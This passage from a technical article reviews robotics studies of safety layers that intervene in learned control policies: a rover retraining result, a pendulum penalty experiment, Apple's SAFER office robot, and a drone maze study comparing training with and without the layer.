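| Monitor would intervene | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Retraining cut interventions by 92%, and the policy also reached the target more often. Continuing the original training for three million steps helped less, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations the rover had met. Timeouts rose at first, so stopping at 50,000 updates would have produced a safer policy that got stuck more often.

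The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the result shows that a robot can adapt to one building, but not that the improvement would carry over to another.

The penalty matters because a policy trained only on corrected commands never learns that its own were bad. In a separate experiment with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each dangerous command with a safe one from the fallback and trained the policy only on the replacement. The resulting policy gave a dangerous command in all 1,000 tests, on average after about 15 of 500 steps. When they penalised the policy's own dangerous commands instead, it gave none in 1,000 tests. The result was the same with two different learning algorithms.

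### Apple's SAFER

In *SAFER*, Srouji, Thomas and colleagues (2022) used a similar penalty on a real robot at Apple. A human drove the robot through an office, and the system stepped in if it predicted a collision. If the predicted path led to a collision within the time needed to brake, the robot braked fully. If the collision was further off but within twice that time, a learned policy proposed a correction, and the software searched 25 similar commands for the best one.

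The policy lost 35 points for each emergency braking, and it also lost points for driving slowly, coming close to obstacles or departing from the driver's command. Because the brakes intervened before most collisions, the robot could learn in the office with few crashes. Emergency braking also happens more often than collisions, so penalizing it gives the policy a more frequent training signal and helps make up for the weak incentive from rare collisions.

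An experienced driver then followed set routes for an hour with each version of the system:

| System | Average speed | Collisions | Emergency brakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 0.47 m/s | 14 | None available |
| Emergency braking only | 0.31 m/s | 4 | 27 |
| Braking and ordinary search | 0.44 m/s | 2 | 7 |
| Braking and learned policy | 0.53 m/s | 3 | 8 |
| SAFER (braking, learned policy and small search) | 0.51 m/s | 1 | 3 |

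SAFER needed 3 emergency brakings, compared with 27 for the simple system, and drove 65% faster. But most of the reduction came from looking further ahead. Ordinary search, which involves no learning, had already cut the number to 7, and the difference between 7 and 3 in a single hour could easily be chance. Srouji and colleagues also did not test a policy trained without the braking penalty, so how much the penalty itself helped is unclear.

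Another test shows how braking alone can leave a robot stuck. A simple program drove the robot towards a partly closed doorway 30 times. With emergency braking only, the robot never got through, though it collided just three times. With SAFER it got through 27 times without a collision.

A penalty based on the monitor doesn't cover obstacles the monitor can't detect. If the hospital robot's scanner can't detect a tabletop, driving into the table triggers no braking and so no penalty. Developers should therefore keep a separate penalty for collisions, which a simulator can detect exactly.

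### The drone study: a layer during training or afterwards

The drone study by Findeisen and colleagues compares policies trained with and without the safety layer. Both learned by imitating a planner with access to the full map, using up to about 83,000 examples. When the layer was in place, training compared the corrected command with the planner's. Because the layer can hide differences between bad commands, training also compared the policy's own command with the planner's, but gave this comparison a smaller weight.

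The researchers then flew both versions through six new mazes, with the layer on and off. Each figure is the number of flights out of 108 that reached the goal:

| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer off | Trained without layer, layer on | Trained without layer, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
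| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

With the fewest examples, the policy trained with the layer succeeded on 102 flights, compared with 60 for the policy that had the layer added after training. That second policy did worse with the layer than without it, partly because of deadlocks like the one before the bend. The policy trained with the layer output a different sideways acceleration there, which left it enough forward acceleration after the correction to keep moving.

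With more data, the order reversed, but the evidence for this is weak. Every figure in the table is a multiple of six, and the drone started each maze from six different states, so the starting state probably made no difference. That leaves only 18 separate combinations of maze and training run. Counted this way, the first comparison is 17 successes against 10, which would be unlikely by chance, but chance could easily explain the later differences of 15 against 17 and 16 against 17.

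The evidence that the policy depends on the layer is more consistent. At every training set size, the policy trained with the layer made 24 to 36 fewer successful flights when the layer was switched off. Switching it off also caused all six wall collisions in these flights, which happened at one bend and in one training run, and no flight hit a wall with the layer on.

These results come from simulation, and the clearance guarantee covers only the drone's predicted motion, which leaves out disturbances such as wind. They still favour training with the layer for a hospital that has few recordings of its own corridors, but a hospital with plenty of data has little reason to accept a policy that depends on the layer. Either way, developers should also run the policy in simulation with the layer off, because a much higher crash rate would show that the policy depends on the layer to brake.
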